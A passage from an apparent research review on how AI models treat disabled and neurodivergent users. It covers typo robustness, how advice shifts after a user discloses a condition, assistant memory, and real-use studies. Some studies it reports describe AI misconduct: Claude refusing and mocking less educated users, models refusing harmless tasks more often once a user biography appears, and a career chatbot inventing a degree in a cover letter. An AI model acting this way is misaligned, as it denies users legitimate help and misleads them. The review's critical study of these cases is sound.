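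The researchers also tested diagnosis, using about 1,300 cases and simulated patient-doctor conversations. Typing errors lowered accuracy by 6.5 points in multi-turn conversations, but swapping the patient's gender lowered it by 7.4 points and adding exclamation marks by 7.6. Because such different changes caused similar losses, something common to all the altered versions may be partly responsible. Clinicians wrote the cases used in the conversations and software played the patient, so the results show little about how a model copes when a person's own messages are hard to follow.

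Doctors may react to tone too, so a fair test needs a human comparison. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had four models and 36 medical students, whom they call clinicians, make decisions on 800 case descriptions. The models were again GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, this time with a larger version of Palmyra-Med. Three students read each description. Some versions changed the patient's gender or made the language uncertain or colourful, but none added spelling errors. The researchers conclude that these changes influenced the models more than the students.

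This conclusion is doubtful because they measured stability by mutual information, which indicates how well someone's answers to the original messages predict their answers to the altered ones. The models almost never recommended managing at home, and mutual information is low for anyone who nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose a model recommends managing at home for 2 patients in 100 and gives the same answers after the change in tone. Its mutual information is about 0.14 bits. A student who recommends it for half of the 100 patients and then changes ten answers, five in each direction, gets about 0.53 bits. The student appears nearly four times as stable, although only the student changed any answers. The share of changed answers would have been a better measure.

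The researchers did use that measure for a different comparison, in which AI turned the original cases into conversations and then summaries. The students changed their decisions more than the models did, recommending managing at home over 30% more often after reading a summary than after reading the original. An assistant that tidies up a patient's message before a clinician reads it could therefore affect the patient's care, even if its own advice stays the same.

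Neither medical study tested how models respond to bluntness, which developers would need to know to serve many autistic users. Adding "wow" to a message reveals little about how a model treats someone who leaves out pleasantries.

### Tests in which errors mattered less

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) studies software that marks students' short written answers on a test of skills such as collaboration. The test asks students what they would do in situations like a quarrel between two project leaders. The software uses OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and its designers meant it to ignore the quality of the writing.

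The researchers randomly replaced, deleted or inserted characters in 545 answers and had the software mark them again. The average mark fell from 3.11 out of 5 to 2.98 when they changed 30% of the characters. At that rate, "These results indicate" became "These esflts indicape" in their example. The average then dropped quickly, to 2.24 at 40% and 1.70 at 50%.

Simpler writing made little difference either. When another model rewrote the answers, the average mark was 2.89 at about a third-grade US reading level and 3.22 at about a thirteenth-grade level. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they examined only one system. Still, the result shows that designers can make a model disregard bad spelling. Walsh and Ivan also cite research in which spelling errors had a large effect on the marks that trained people gave, so replacing the software with a person would not necessarily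 help a dyslexic student.

Studies of typing errors in other tasks have produced mixed results. *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?* (2023) reported that misspelling 5% of the text had only a slight effect. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey of the field, reported that the few researchers who had tested large language models on misspellings all found some loss of performance.

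Typing errors seem to reduce models' accuracy more on some tasks than on others. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models in 12 languages, using simulated slips such as hitting a neighbouring key. Errors in 10% of words barely changed the Qwen models' scores at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was more sensitive to errors. Gemma models answered about 48% of these problems correctly without typing errors and about 33% with errors in 40% of words.

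Errors often lowered larger models' scores less. With errors in 10% of words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%. The Qwen models did not follow this pattern. The effect also varied by language. At this error rate, Gemma's average score fell by 11.9% in Russian but did not fall in English.

In Japanese, mistyped keys lowered models' accuracy more than wrong words with the right pronunciation. Typists usually enter Japanese words by sound in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese script, so a single wrong key can produce nonsense. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested 11 models on 384 multiple-choice questions. Swapping two keys lowered average accuracy from 60.9% to 56.2%, and replacing one lowered it to 54.2%. Choosing a wrong word with the same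 pronunciation lowered it only to 60.5%. In one question, this changed "currently" to "original sin", and a model still answered correctly.

Legal questions have been tested only on a small scale. Lou and Shin added a typing error every two, three or four words to 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams, then gave them to three older OpenAI models. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. Accuracy also fell when they surrounded the questions with irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery. A real client's irrelevant details would be harder to ignore because they would be about the dispute.

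### Why the results differ

Mild errors do not explain the scoring study's reassuring result. If each character has a 30% chance of changing, a six-letter word has only about a 12% chance of surviving intact (0.7⁶). The mathematics test caused a large drop even at its middle setting, which left most words untouched.

The results probably differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Suppose errors in patients' messages cause a model to send four people in 100 home instead of to a clinic, and four others to a clinic instead of home. Eight people get different advice, but the number sent to a clinic stays the same. Typing errors had a roughly similar effect in *The Medium is the Message*, with much more change overall than in any one direction. Walsh and Ivan report average marks, so individual students could have gained or lost marks without changing the average.

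The effect of atypical writing also depends on the task. An answer about collaboration contains many clues to its meaning, so a marker can miss several and still understand it. A mathematics problem may depend on one word, such as "each" or "left". If misreadings spoil 3% of the steps in six-step solutions, about 17% of the solutions will fail. Medical advice is also sensitive, because a slight change in wording can change the recommendation when the choice between staying home and going to a clinic is close.

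Newer and larger models probably cope better with spelling, although the evidence is indirect. Both medical studies used GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now old, while the scoring software used GPT-5 models. None of these studies compared old and new models on the same medical messages, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains. FABLE included open-weight models from 2026 and still found that weaker prompts got weaker answers, so the problem may not have gone away. A capable current assistant will probably answer a simple English request with a few misspellings as well as usual. This is much less certain when the message is disorganised, hesitant or missing something important.

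### The lack of tests on disabled people's own writing

None of these experiments was designed to test text written by people with dyslexia, aphasia or an intellectual disability, and such tests seem to be very rare. This is the biggest gap in the evidence on writing, because a duty of accommodation would apply most directly to these people.

Several studies with promising titles do not test whether an assistant answers people with aphasia or dyslexia as well as it answers others. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025) checks whether a model's own writing shows signs of aphasia, such as missing grammatical words. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compares models with aphasic patients. *Generating Completions for Broca's Aphasic Sentences Using Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer because it trains models to turn fragments into full sentences,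 but the training examples are artificial and imitate speech. *LaMPost* (2022) describes a tool that helps adults with dyslexia write emails.

The main advantage of simulated errors is that researchers can change the spelling and nothing else, so any difference in the answers must come from the spelling. A model's failure on such a test gives dyslexic users reason to worry, but a pass gives them less reassurance, because results depend heavily on how researchers make the errors. Zhao and colleagues gave one Gemma model mathematics problems with errors in 70% of words. It solved 12.0% of them when the errors were random, 16.4% when the errors were ones that Wikipedia editors had corrected, and 38.8% when the errors were simulated keyboard slips.

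Dyslexic spelling doesn't closely resemble any of these. It often follows the sound of a word, and a writer may misspell the same word in the same way every time, so one error can affect every mention of the subject. Spelling software can make matters worse by turning "definatly" into "defiantly", a correctly spelt word with the wrong meaning. The Japanese result suggests that models can often work out what was meant when a wrong word sounds right. But those questions came with four possible answers, which would have helped the models guess what the question was about.

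Second-language writing can share some features with disabled users' writing, such as a small vocabulary, short sentences and missing grammatical words. Poor results with second-language writing are a reason to test with disabled users, but they don't show how well those users would fare. Someone writing in a second language may have planned the whole request in their first, while someone with aphasia may lack the word in any language. FABLE is even less direct evidence, because its prompts are machine translations rather than learners' own writing. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to reproduce every pattern in non-native writing. They also removed the shortest 5% of prompts and kept only 30% of those under 30 tokens, because the fluency of very short texts is hard to judge. People with aphasia and people who type with their eyes are most likely to send such short prompts.

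Neither stand-in captures what people leave out. In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025), a study of communication aids, people with aphasia often simplified their messages and held back part of what they needed. A person with an intellectual disability might also leave out something the assistant needs to know, such as which medicine they are asking about. The message may be short, correctly spelt and clear, but ask for less than the person wants.

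People with aphasia may also use a related word in place of the one they cannot find. One participant in the same study could not think of "sugar" and said "coffee", and his mother understood. An assistant that received "coffee" in a shopping list would probably order coffee, because there would be no visible error to correct. When this happens to another participant, her husband asks, "Do you mean chicken?"

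## Experiments in which the model is told about the user

In employment law, a disabled worker usually benefits from making a need known, because the employer then has to look for an adjustment. A language model may not respond in the same way. If a user mentions being autistic, the model may adapt its answer to that person, or it may rely on generalizations about autistic people from its training text.

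Researchers use matched-pair tests, which compare a model's answers to two inputs that differ in only one feature. They add or remove a statement about the user and keep the question and its spelling the same.

### Advice for people who say they are autistic

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected about 345,000 answers from six models to see whether mentioning autism changes everyday advice. They took 12 stereotypes from earlier research, such as that autistic people are introverted, obsessive, dangerous or uninterested in romance, and wrote a dilemma with two options for each. In one dilemma, colleagues invite the user for drinks after a long day, and the user asks whether to join them or politely decline. Each of the six models then wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, which gave 120 per stereotype.

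Wohn and colleagues first checked that each set of dilemmas could measure its intended stereotype, since a model might change its advice about drinks for reasons other than taking the user for an introvert. They tested whether the advice changed when the user stated the trait outright. For the stereotype of poor social skills, they added "I have poor social skills" to one copy of a dilemma and "I have good social skills" to another, with five wordings of each statement, and counted how often a model chose each option. The advice differed significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. They then compared the models' choices with and without a sentence such as "I am autistic" in the dilemmas.

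Mentioning autism changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations. The largest effect was on invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining 74.4% of the time when the user mentioned autism and 15.5% of the time otherwise. On average, the six models became about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining. Most of them also leaned towards familiar choices over new ones and staying at home over going on a date. They became less likely to recommend confronting someone, but this change was smaller. Mentioning autism made almost no difference in dilemmas about low intelligence, honesty and meanness.

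Wohn and colleagues measure the size of a change by dividing the difference between two rates by the larger one:

gap = |P₁ − P₀| / max(P₁, P₀)

Here P₁ is how often a model recommends an option when the user mentions autism, and P₀ is how often it does so otherwise. For Claude's advice to decline, the gap is (74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4, or 0.79. This measure can mislead, because a rise from 1% to 2% gives the same gap of 0.5 as a rise from 40% to 80%. Statistical significance is not much help either, because with 1,200 answers on each side, a difference of about four percentage points is enough to reach it. The plain percentages better show what a user would notice.

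Stereotypes explain only part of the effect. If a model treated autistic users as introverts, telling it "I am autistic" should change its advice most in the same dilemmas as telling it that the user is introverted. Wohn and colleagues found this pattern for some stereotypes, especially obsessiveness, but the average correlation was low, from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek. Most models became more cautious about dating when told the user was autistic, but not mainly in the dilemmas where a user's lack of interest in romance changed their advice. They may simply become more careful with anyone who mentions a condition.

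The models also had to pick one of two options, so they could not suggest an accommodation, such as going for an hour or asking the colleagues to choose a quieter bar. Either would help a tired autistic person take part, which is the purpose of the legal duty. Advice to stay at home leaves the barrier in place, though on some evenings it may be what the person wants. Real users rarely ask for a choice between two fixed options, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current assistant gives such advice.

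### What autistic people thought of the advice

Wohn, who is autistic, then interviewed 11 autistic adults. She showed them charts of the results, along with pairs of answers written with and without the disclosure. The participants disagreed about the same advice. When a model discouraged asking out a romantic partner, one participant was furious and said such advice could do real harm, while another thought it made some sense. One said of the cautious advice, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Another welcomed caution because she did not want an assistant to push her into burnout.

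They also disagreed about style. Several liked the answers written after a disclosure for being more specific and listing things to do, while others found them clinical or condescending. The paper's title comes from a participant who objected to a cold answer by asking whether it was meant for Spock, the unemotional character in *Star Trek*.

One participant assumed from a chart that the model had been condescending, but she changed her mind after reading its explanation, which was about the autistic person's comfort. Users may therefore struggle to spot biased advice themselves. A model can give a sensible reason for every answer, and a user who sees only one answer can't know that autistic people get the cautious version far more often. The explanation also may not describe what changed the advice.

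Most of the 11 would still mention autism when asking for advice about other people. The one who would not was worried that mentioning it might change how the assistant phrased its answers.

### A profile compared with explicit instructions

*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its benchmark, NDBench, has 24 prompts, including requests for help with planning, accounts of distress and questions about how to seem more normal. The prompts were paired with four invented users: one with ADHD, one autistic, one dyslexic, and one both autistic and with ADHD. Each model answered every prompt for each user under three conditions: no system prompt, a system prompt with the user's profile, and a system prompt with the profile followed by four instructions. This gave 576 answers.

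The models were instructed to use headings and lists, to break tasks into small steps, to acknowledge the user's situation briefly before advising, and not to recommend masking.

With the profile alone, answers had about 1.6 more headings than the baseline and were about 39 tokens longer, and words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per answer to fewer than one for every two answers. With the instructions added, answers had 2.2 more headings than the baseline and were 84 tokens longer. But the profile described how the user liked answers laid out, how much detail they wanted and in what tone, as well as naming a condition. The models may have been following those preferences, so NDBench cannot show how a diagnosis by itself affects answers.

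Two language models acting as judges also scored how far each answer encouraged masking, from 0 to 4:

| System prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Profile only | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Profile and instructions | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The instructions reduced the score by 36% for GPT-5 and 44% for Claude. One of them forbade this kind of advice, so a fall is unsurprising. The profile alone had almost no effect on the score, which is more informative. The models adjusted the layout for a neurodivergent user but encouraged masking about as much as before. The scores were low throughout, partly because most of the prompts do not invite such advice. The largest fall was on the questions about seeming normal. The exact reductions are uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Gupta and Buryi give the scores with instructions as 0.40 and 0.29, which would make both reductions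 nearly 50%.

The judges scored six kinds of problem but agreed well enough on only two, masking and how well an answer acknowledged the user's feelings. Gupta and Buryi measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and had set a minimum of 0.67. Their text gives 0.835 for masking and 0.735 for acknowledgement, while their table gives 0.808 and 0.700. All four values are above the minimum, so the discrepancy does not affect which results count.

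Agreement between the two judges (alpha) was close to zero on stereotyping, refusal and treating the user's traits as an illness, and −0.70 on infantilising language. Gupta and Buryi take the low agreement on these four measures as a sign that such problems are uncommon. That could be true of the three near zero, since alpha can be very low when nearly every score is the same. But −0.70 suggests that one judge consistently gave higher scores than the other. NDBench's results therefore don't show whether these models talk down to neurodivergent users.

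Less advice to mask is not always better for the person asking. In one prompt, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" in meetings asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Without a system prompt, both models gave practical tips for behaving as colleagues expect. With the instructions, both rejected the idea of acting normal and offered ways to work out what the boss meant. Research that Gupta and Buryi cite links masking to psychological harm, which supports the reply given with the instructions. But someone who has decided to mask in one weekly meeting to keep a job might prefer the practical tips. No neurodivergent people rated the answers, so their preferences are unknown.

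### Biographies, refusals and referrals

Information about a user can also affect whether an answer is factually correct. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3 multiple-choice questions preceded by short user biographies. The biographies differed in the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

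On 817 questions designed to tempt people into common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when a biography described the user as having little education or being a non-native speaker than when there was no biography. On 1,000 science exam questions, Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users, but the drop for GPT-4 was small and not statistically significant.

Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when it saw no biography. The other two models refused these users no more often than when they saw no biography. Reading the refusals, the researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users. In one, Claude declined a question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", though it gave other users the answers to questions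 like these. It used people's backgrounds to judge what they could understand, much as an assistant might use a dyslexic user's spelling.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be part of the cause. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that match what they already believe, and a model could learn to give such answers to people who seem uninformed. They did not test this explanation. They acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. None of the biographies mentioned a disability.

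MIT News presented the study as new research in February 2026, but the models tested are from 2023 and 2024, and companies have replaced them several times since. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. Zhou and colleagues tested models released as recently as 2026 and found that weaker prompts got weaker answers, but they varied how the user wrote and did not give the models a biography of the user.

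The nearest thing to a retest is about agents. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave eight models 176 multi-step tasks under three conditions. In the first there was no biography. In the second, the user was a project coordinator who reads, watches films and sometimes travels. The third added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The table shows how often four of the models refused harmless tasks:

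| Model | No biography | Plain biography | With mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

These rates are probably much higher than they would be for everyday requests, because the tasks are harmless counterparts of malicious ones, so the differences between columns are more useful than the rates themselves. More than half of the increase for Opus came from the plain biography, which contains nothing sensitive. The further increase from the mental health sentence was not statistically significant for any of the eight models after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. If the study had compared only the first and last columns, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the disclosure.

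Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used a control with no biography, so including any biography at all may have contributed to their results. This cannot explain all of them, because Claude did better for some highly educated users than it did in the control.

Yildirim also tested three models with sentences about a physical disability and a chronic illness, but these sentences did not consistently have the same effect. Caution about mental health may therefore be a special case, perhaps because companies train models to treat it as a safety matter.

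That training can make models sensitive to minor remarks. For *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) wrote 840 short messages about 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, at four levels of severity, and sent them to eight models. Referrals to professional help rose sharply between no symptom and a mild one, such as "I've been tossing and turning in bed." The models differed widely in how they responded to greater severity. The mental health first aid guidelines the researchers used imply that referrals should rise as symptoms get worse or last longer, but Benson and colleagues do not treat more referrals as better or worse. A suggestion to see a professional could, however, be an unwelcome change of subject for someone who mentions poor sleep while asking for help with a timetable.

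### Questions about disability

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compared answers to 234 neutral questions with answers to 2,106 versions that mention one of nine kinds of disability. In a typical pair, one question is how parents can support children's education at home, and the other is how they can support the education of children with vision impairments. The answers came from 21 models, and another language model scored them for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity.

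The answer about disability scored at least 5% lower in 22.8% of pairs for Phi-3.5-mini, 29.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 48.8% for GPT-4o and 56.8% for the smallest Qwen model. Speech impairments had the highest rate of any disability, at 47.6%, and technology had the highest of the six subject areas, at 47.7%.

These figures may overstate the effect, because some answers would score lower by chance. Suppose the judge gives whole marks out of ten, and two equally good answers get the same mark 30% of the time. The answer given after disability was mentioned would then score lower in 35% of pairs even if the mention had no effect. Knowing how often that answer scored higher would help show how much of the difference is real. Chance is not the whole explanation, though, because Panda and colleagues found a significant fall in the average score for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about visual impairment.

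AccessEval also isn't a test of disclosure, because the person asking in the example is a parent who may have no disability, and the second question needs specialist knowledge that the first does not. A lower score may mean that models know less about vision impairment, not that they treat blind users worse. That lack of knowledge would still be a problem for disabled people, who are likely to ask such questions often. Some mistakes were basic. Models recommended captions to people with visual impairments and screen readers to people with hearing impairments, and one invented a credit card programme for people with mental health conditions.

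In *Who's Asking?*, Hari, Panda and colleagues (2025) used the same questions to test what else models infer from a mention of disability. They asked eight open models to guess the writer's gender, income, education and background. Llama 3.3 usually guessed that the writer was male, but only 15.3% of the time when the question mentioned a sensory or cognitive disorder. The researchers asked for these guesses, so the result does not show that models make them unprompted. But if a model did associate a disability with poor education, a user who disclosed only a disability could face the problem that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

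### When a chatbot remembers a disability

Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, but they warn that memory features could create much the same situation. An assistant with memory saves facts about the user and draws on them in later conversations, so a remark about a disability in March may influence an answer about holidays in June. Users often do not choose what it saves. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had health information stored.

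Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the US about what they tell AI assistants and what happens afterwards. Seven liked assistants having memory because it saved them from explaining themselves again. For people who type slowly, memory is itself an accommodation. One participant was pleased when ChatGPT remembered their wheelchair and offered accessible ideas without being reminded.

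But assistants also used stored facts where they did not belong. One participant with muscular dystrophy had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. Whenever it advised drinking water in the evening, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. The participant gave up correcting it and now scrolls past the line. Another participant, planning a trip, got the same wheelchair taxi company in every answer. A third, who did research for clients, found that the assistant had mistaken details about a client for facts about the participant.

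An assistant can cause this annoyance even if it judges relevance fairly well. Suppose a fact about someone's disability matters in 5 of 100 conversations. If the assistant brings it up in all 5, and in 10% of the other 95, the user gets 5 useful reminders and 9 or 10 pointless ones.

Asking users to decide in advance what the assistant should remember does not solve this. Of the eight participants who discussed a "remember this" setting for individual messages, four rejected it. One said it was impossible to know beforehand when a fact would matter. Two participants judged a reminder by whether it was relevant to the current task, and one of them also wanted the assistant to say what information it was using and why. Giving that explanation seems easier to build than a test of relevance. If an answer begins "Because you told me you use a wheelchair", the user can correct a mistake at once.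 The user may not notice a silent adjustment, such as leaving out every restaurant with stairs when the booking is for someone else.

Memory also failed in the opposite way when assistants ignored a physical limit that a participant had stated, which happened to five participants. When the participant with muscular dystrophy mentioned feeling unwell, the assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk. An assistant warned another participant, who has spinal muscular atrophy and cannot stand, not to stand up too quickly after taking a medicine. Taheri and colleagues propose that assistants check each recommendation against the user's stated limits before giving it. The check would have to compare meanings, since "take a walk" and "uses a power wheelchair" share no keywords, but current language models should be able to do that easily.

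The study is small, and most participants were experienced users of technology, so its counts are weak evidence of how common these failures are. People with less experience might have more trouble, because participants coped partly by keeping separate accounts for different purposes and regularly checking what the assistant had stored.

### Stating a diagnosis and stating a need

A user who states a diagnosis tells the model what group they belong to, but the model has to infer what to change. After "I am autistic", a model might reasonably use more literal wording, mention the noise at a party or change nothing. If the user writes "use short sentences and no idioms", the model has much less to infer, and anyone can check whether it complied. The NDBench results fit this distinction, since the models changed the layout when the profile described layout, but gave less advice to mask only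 when an instruction mentioned masking.

Many disabled people already prefer to state their needs rather than their diagnosis. When Taheri and colleagues asked 12 participants whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction, such as avoiding asterisks because a screen reader says them aloud. One participant had told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair but had never named the condition behind it. Several people Wohn and colleagues interviewed also recommended describing relevant traits instead of saying "I am autistic".

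Describing a trait also has risks. When Wohn and colleagues checked their dilemmas, statements about traits changed the advice in nearly every combination of model and stereotype, so someone who writes "I'm introverted" may get the same advice to stay at home as someone who mentions autism. Including the goal would probably work better, as in "I want to go, but loud bars tire me out. How can I make it easier?" None of these researchers had disabled people judge the answers to a request like that against the answers to a bare diagnosis, so the advantage of stating a need is plausible but unproven.

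Sometimes it is better to state the diagnosis. It is essential for many medical questions, and it helps people who do not know which adjustments exist or for whom every word is an effort. Someone with aphasia can write "I have aphasia" in three words, but might need ten minutes to list everything that would help. Two participants in the memory study similarly named their conditions because they expected the assistant to know what followed from them. It often did not, as the warning about standing up shows.

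When a diagnosis doesn't make clear how to answer a user, the assistant could find out by asking a narrow question about the answer, such as whether the user wants shorter sentences. No participant in the memory study suggested, unprompted, that assistants ask about the disability itself.

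## Logs, surveys and interviews from real use

Researchers invented the users in most of these experiments. Real users have their own purposes, and many say that AI helps them in ways nothing else does. But researchers reach them through a particular product, website or clinic, which affects whose experiences they record.

### A career chatbot that knew the diagnosis

Mentra, an employment platform with more than 46,000 neurodivergent users, deployed a chatbot built on GPT-4 to give career advice, write cover letters and emails, and help people prepare for interviews. The chatbot had access to each user's profile, including work history, skills and diagnosis. *Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users* (Hall, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analyses 348 conversation logs from 271 of these users, 60% of whom were autistic. It also draws on interviews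 with 15 neurodivergent people.

In one cover letter, the chatbot invented a bachelor's degree in graphic design and claimed skills the user did not have. An applicant who sent the letter without noticing these errors could later lose the job for lying. The chatbot also used stock phrases such as "quick learner" and "thrives in fast-paced environments", which participants found inauthentic. These phrases describe the kind of workplace that many neurodivergent people avoid, so the letter could help someone get a job that suits them badly.

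Access to the profile did little to prevent this. The chatbot missed preferences that the profile only implied, such as a preference for freelance work or a career outside a hierarchy. When users wrote something vague or anxious, it gave generic advice instead of asking what they meant. Only users who knew more about AI could get better answers by giving explicit instructions.

Many participants lacked the confidence to correct the chatbot, and some blamed themselves for its mistakes. This weakens the proposal that an assistant should treat repeated corrections as a request for accommodation, because people who blame themselves may never correct it. Hall and colleagues recommend showing users which of their data each suggestion is based on and letting them approve or change the chatbot's interpretation. The invented degree would have been easy to spot if the draft had marked it as missing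 from the profile.

Current models probably invent fewer degrees, but the stock phrases may be harder to get rid of, since so many cover letters contain them. GPB's *Developing large language model for neurodivergent job seekers* (2026) describes a newer career coach for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, built by a team under Jennifer Kim, one of Hall's co-authors. The coach starts from information the user uploads, such as a résumé, so the user does not have to explain everything in a prompt. Mentra's chatbot had that kind of information too, so the coach will have to use it better.

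### Help with other people, and its cost

Mentra's chatbot changed people's style without being asked, but many autistic people ask ChatGPT to change theirs. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit, X and Tumblr for posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. They found 6,013 posts, and 3,984 remained after a language model removed irrelevant ones. Ma then excluded by hand posts that described someone else's experience, so there are fewer than 3,984 first-person accounts.

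Some users relied on ChatGPT to get started on a task. They typed in everything they had to do, in any order, and asked it to set priorities. One user wrote, "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help", and reported that ChatGPT helped. Others liked not having to mask, because a chatbot takes no offence at a blunt reply. Some liked being able to ask for support repeatedly without tiring their families.

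Users also had ChatGPT explain confusing messages and soften their own. One wanted to tell a colleague, "I contacted you about this 3 times in the past week". ChatGPT wrote a calm message asking the colleague to take the lead on the problem. The part the user quoted doesn't mention the three earlier attempts, which may have been the strongest point. An assistant asked to change only the tone of a message can easily change its substance too.

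Some people became too dependent on this help. One user could no longer send an email without ChatGPT and called it "the ultimate masking", because other people were really dealing with an algorithm. An assistant could still rewrite messages, but make only the smallest change that achieves the user's aim and point out what it changed.

Ma and colleagues propose adding some friction to prevent dependence. That might help the person who could no longer write an email alone, but it would be a new barrier for someone who uses ChatGPT because starting a task is so hard. The researchers also warn that the chatbot's agreeableness can reinforce delusions. The posts they quote are weak evidence for this, since most either warn others against self-diagnosis or joke that ChatGPT agreed it was autistic itself. They even count as a benefit one case of self-diagnosis, in which a user felt certain of being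 autistic after completing a questionnaire ChatGPT had written.

*Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier study that covers more conditions. The researchers analysed 1,653 Reddit posts, comments and replies about chatbots, written between November 2022 and January 2024, from 27 communities about autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia. They had identified 61 communities for neurodivergent people, but the other 34 had too few posts to study. People used chatbots as tutors that would not judge them for asking too many questions, as a supplement to therapy they could not fully afford, and as translators between neurodivergent and neurotypical people.

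Users often complained that the answers were too neurotypical and did not reflect how they think. People with reading and writing difficulties also found it hard to use a tool that depended so heavily on text. In response, users reworded their prompts by trial and error and shared the versions that worked. These prompts are useful evidence of what they want, but writing them is unpaid work that other users do not have to do. Most major chatbots now accept speech and images, so the reliance on text is probably a less serious problem than it was.

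The preference for chatbots is a reason for assistants to be careful about asking clarifying questions. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* describes a study in which autistic workers took their own problems at work to a chatbot and to a human adviser disguised as one. They overwhelmingly preferred the real chatbot, which gave quick answers, usually in bullet points. The human often asked what they wanted to do and why, which most of them disliked. However, a coach who supports autistic job-seekers thought some of the chatbot's advice was questionable. Mentra's users, by contrast, had a chatbot that asked too few questions. An assistant could give a short provisional answer first and then ask one optional question.

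### Voice assistants

*The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of disabled people's experiences with AI. The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 US adults between July and October 2025, of whom 1,070 had a disability or health condition. All of them already used AI at least occasionally. The foundation designed the survey with disability organisations, wrote it in plain language and let people answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language.

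Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa were the most widely used kind of AI, at 88% of the sample. Blind and low-vision people used them for more purposes than sighted people did. For example, 82% of blind and low-vision users dictated messages, compared with 54% of sighted users. A working voice assistant is therefore already an accommodation for many people, even though its makers designed it for everyone.

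*Harms of AI in Various Contexts*, a chapter of the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, describes people repeating themselves, changing how they spoke and faking an accent so that voice assistants would understand them. One assistant misheard a dictated text and sent profanity to a colleague. Other assistants called former partners or the emergency services by mistake. About 11% of both disabled and non-disabled respondents (121 and 76 people) described a voice assistant's mistake that had hurt them or made life harder.

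That similarity does not mean voice assistants work equally well for people with atypical speech. Most of the disabled participants had conditions that don't necessarily affect speech, such as blindness or chronic illness, and only 31 said they had a speech disability. Even a 40% rate among those 31 would have raised the rate for all 1,070 disabled participants by less than one percentage point. According to the American Foundation for the Blind, being misunderstood was an especially serious problem for people with speech disabilities, deaf people and people with accents.

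*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* reports a smaller survey of 40 adults who stutter and 30 speech therapists. The researchers sent questionnaires in English and Spanish through therapists' professional networks and local communities, and did not pay respondents. About 42% of the people who stutter did not use voice-based AI. Those who did often described mainstream assistants as barely accessible or inaccessible, and complained that the assistants stop listening during a block, a repetition or a long pause. Lea and colleagues found the same complaint in their survey for Apple three years earlier.

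Most respondents rated their stutter as mild to moderate but said it got much worse under pressure, for example in interviews or with certain people. People who stutter preferred a transcript of what they had meant to say, whereas therapists wanted every repetition included so that they could assess the stutter. A transcription service could offer both, but an assistant that sends messages should send the intended words.

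### Automated job tests

The foundation also asked recent job-seekers about tests and interviews run by a computer without a human present, and 197 of them had taken one. The most common type was a multiple-choice test, and the second most common was a video interview in which the computer asked questions aloud. Not all of these systems used AI.

| Problem reported | Disabled job-seekers | Non-disabled job-seekers |
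|---|---|---|
| Not enough time | 10.4% (14 people) | 4.9% (3 people) |
| Had to change their computer's settings or software | 7.4% (10 people) | 1.7% (1 person) |
| Any other trouble | 15.4% (21 people) | 4.9% (3 people) |

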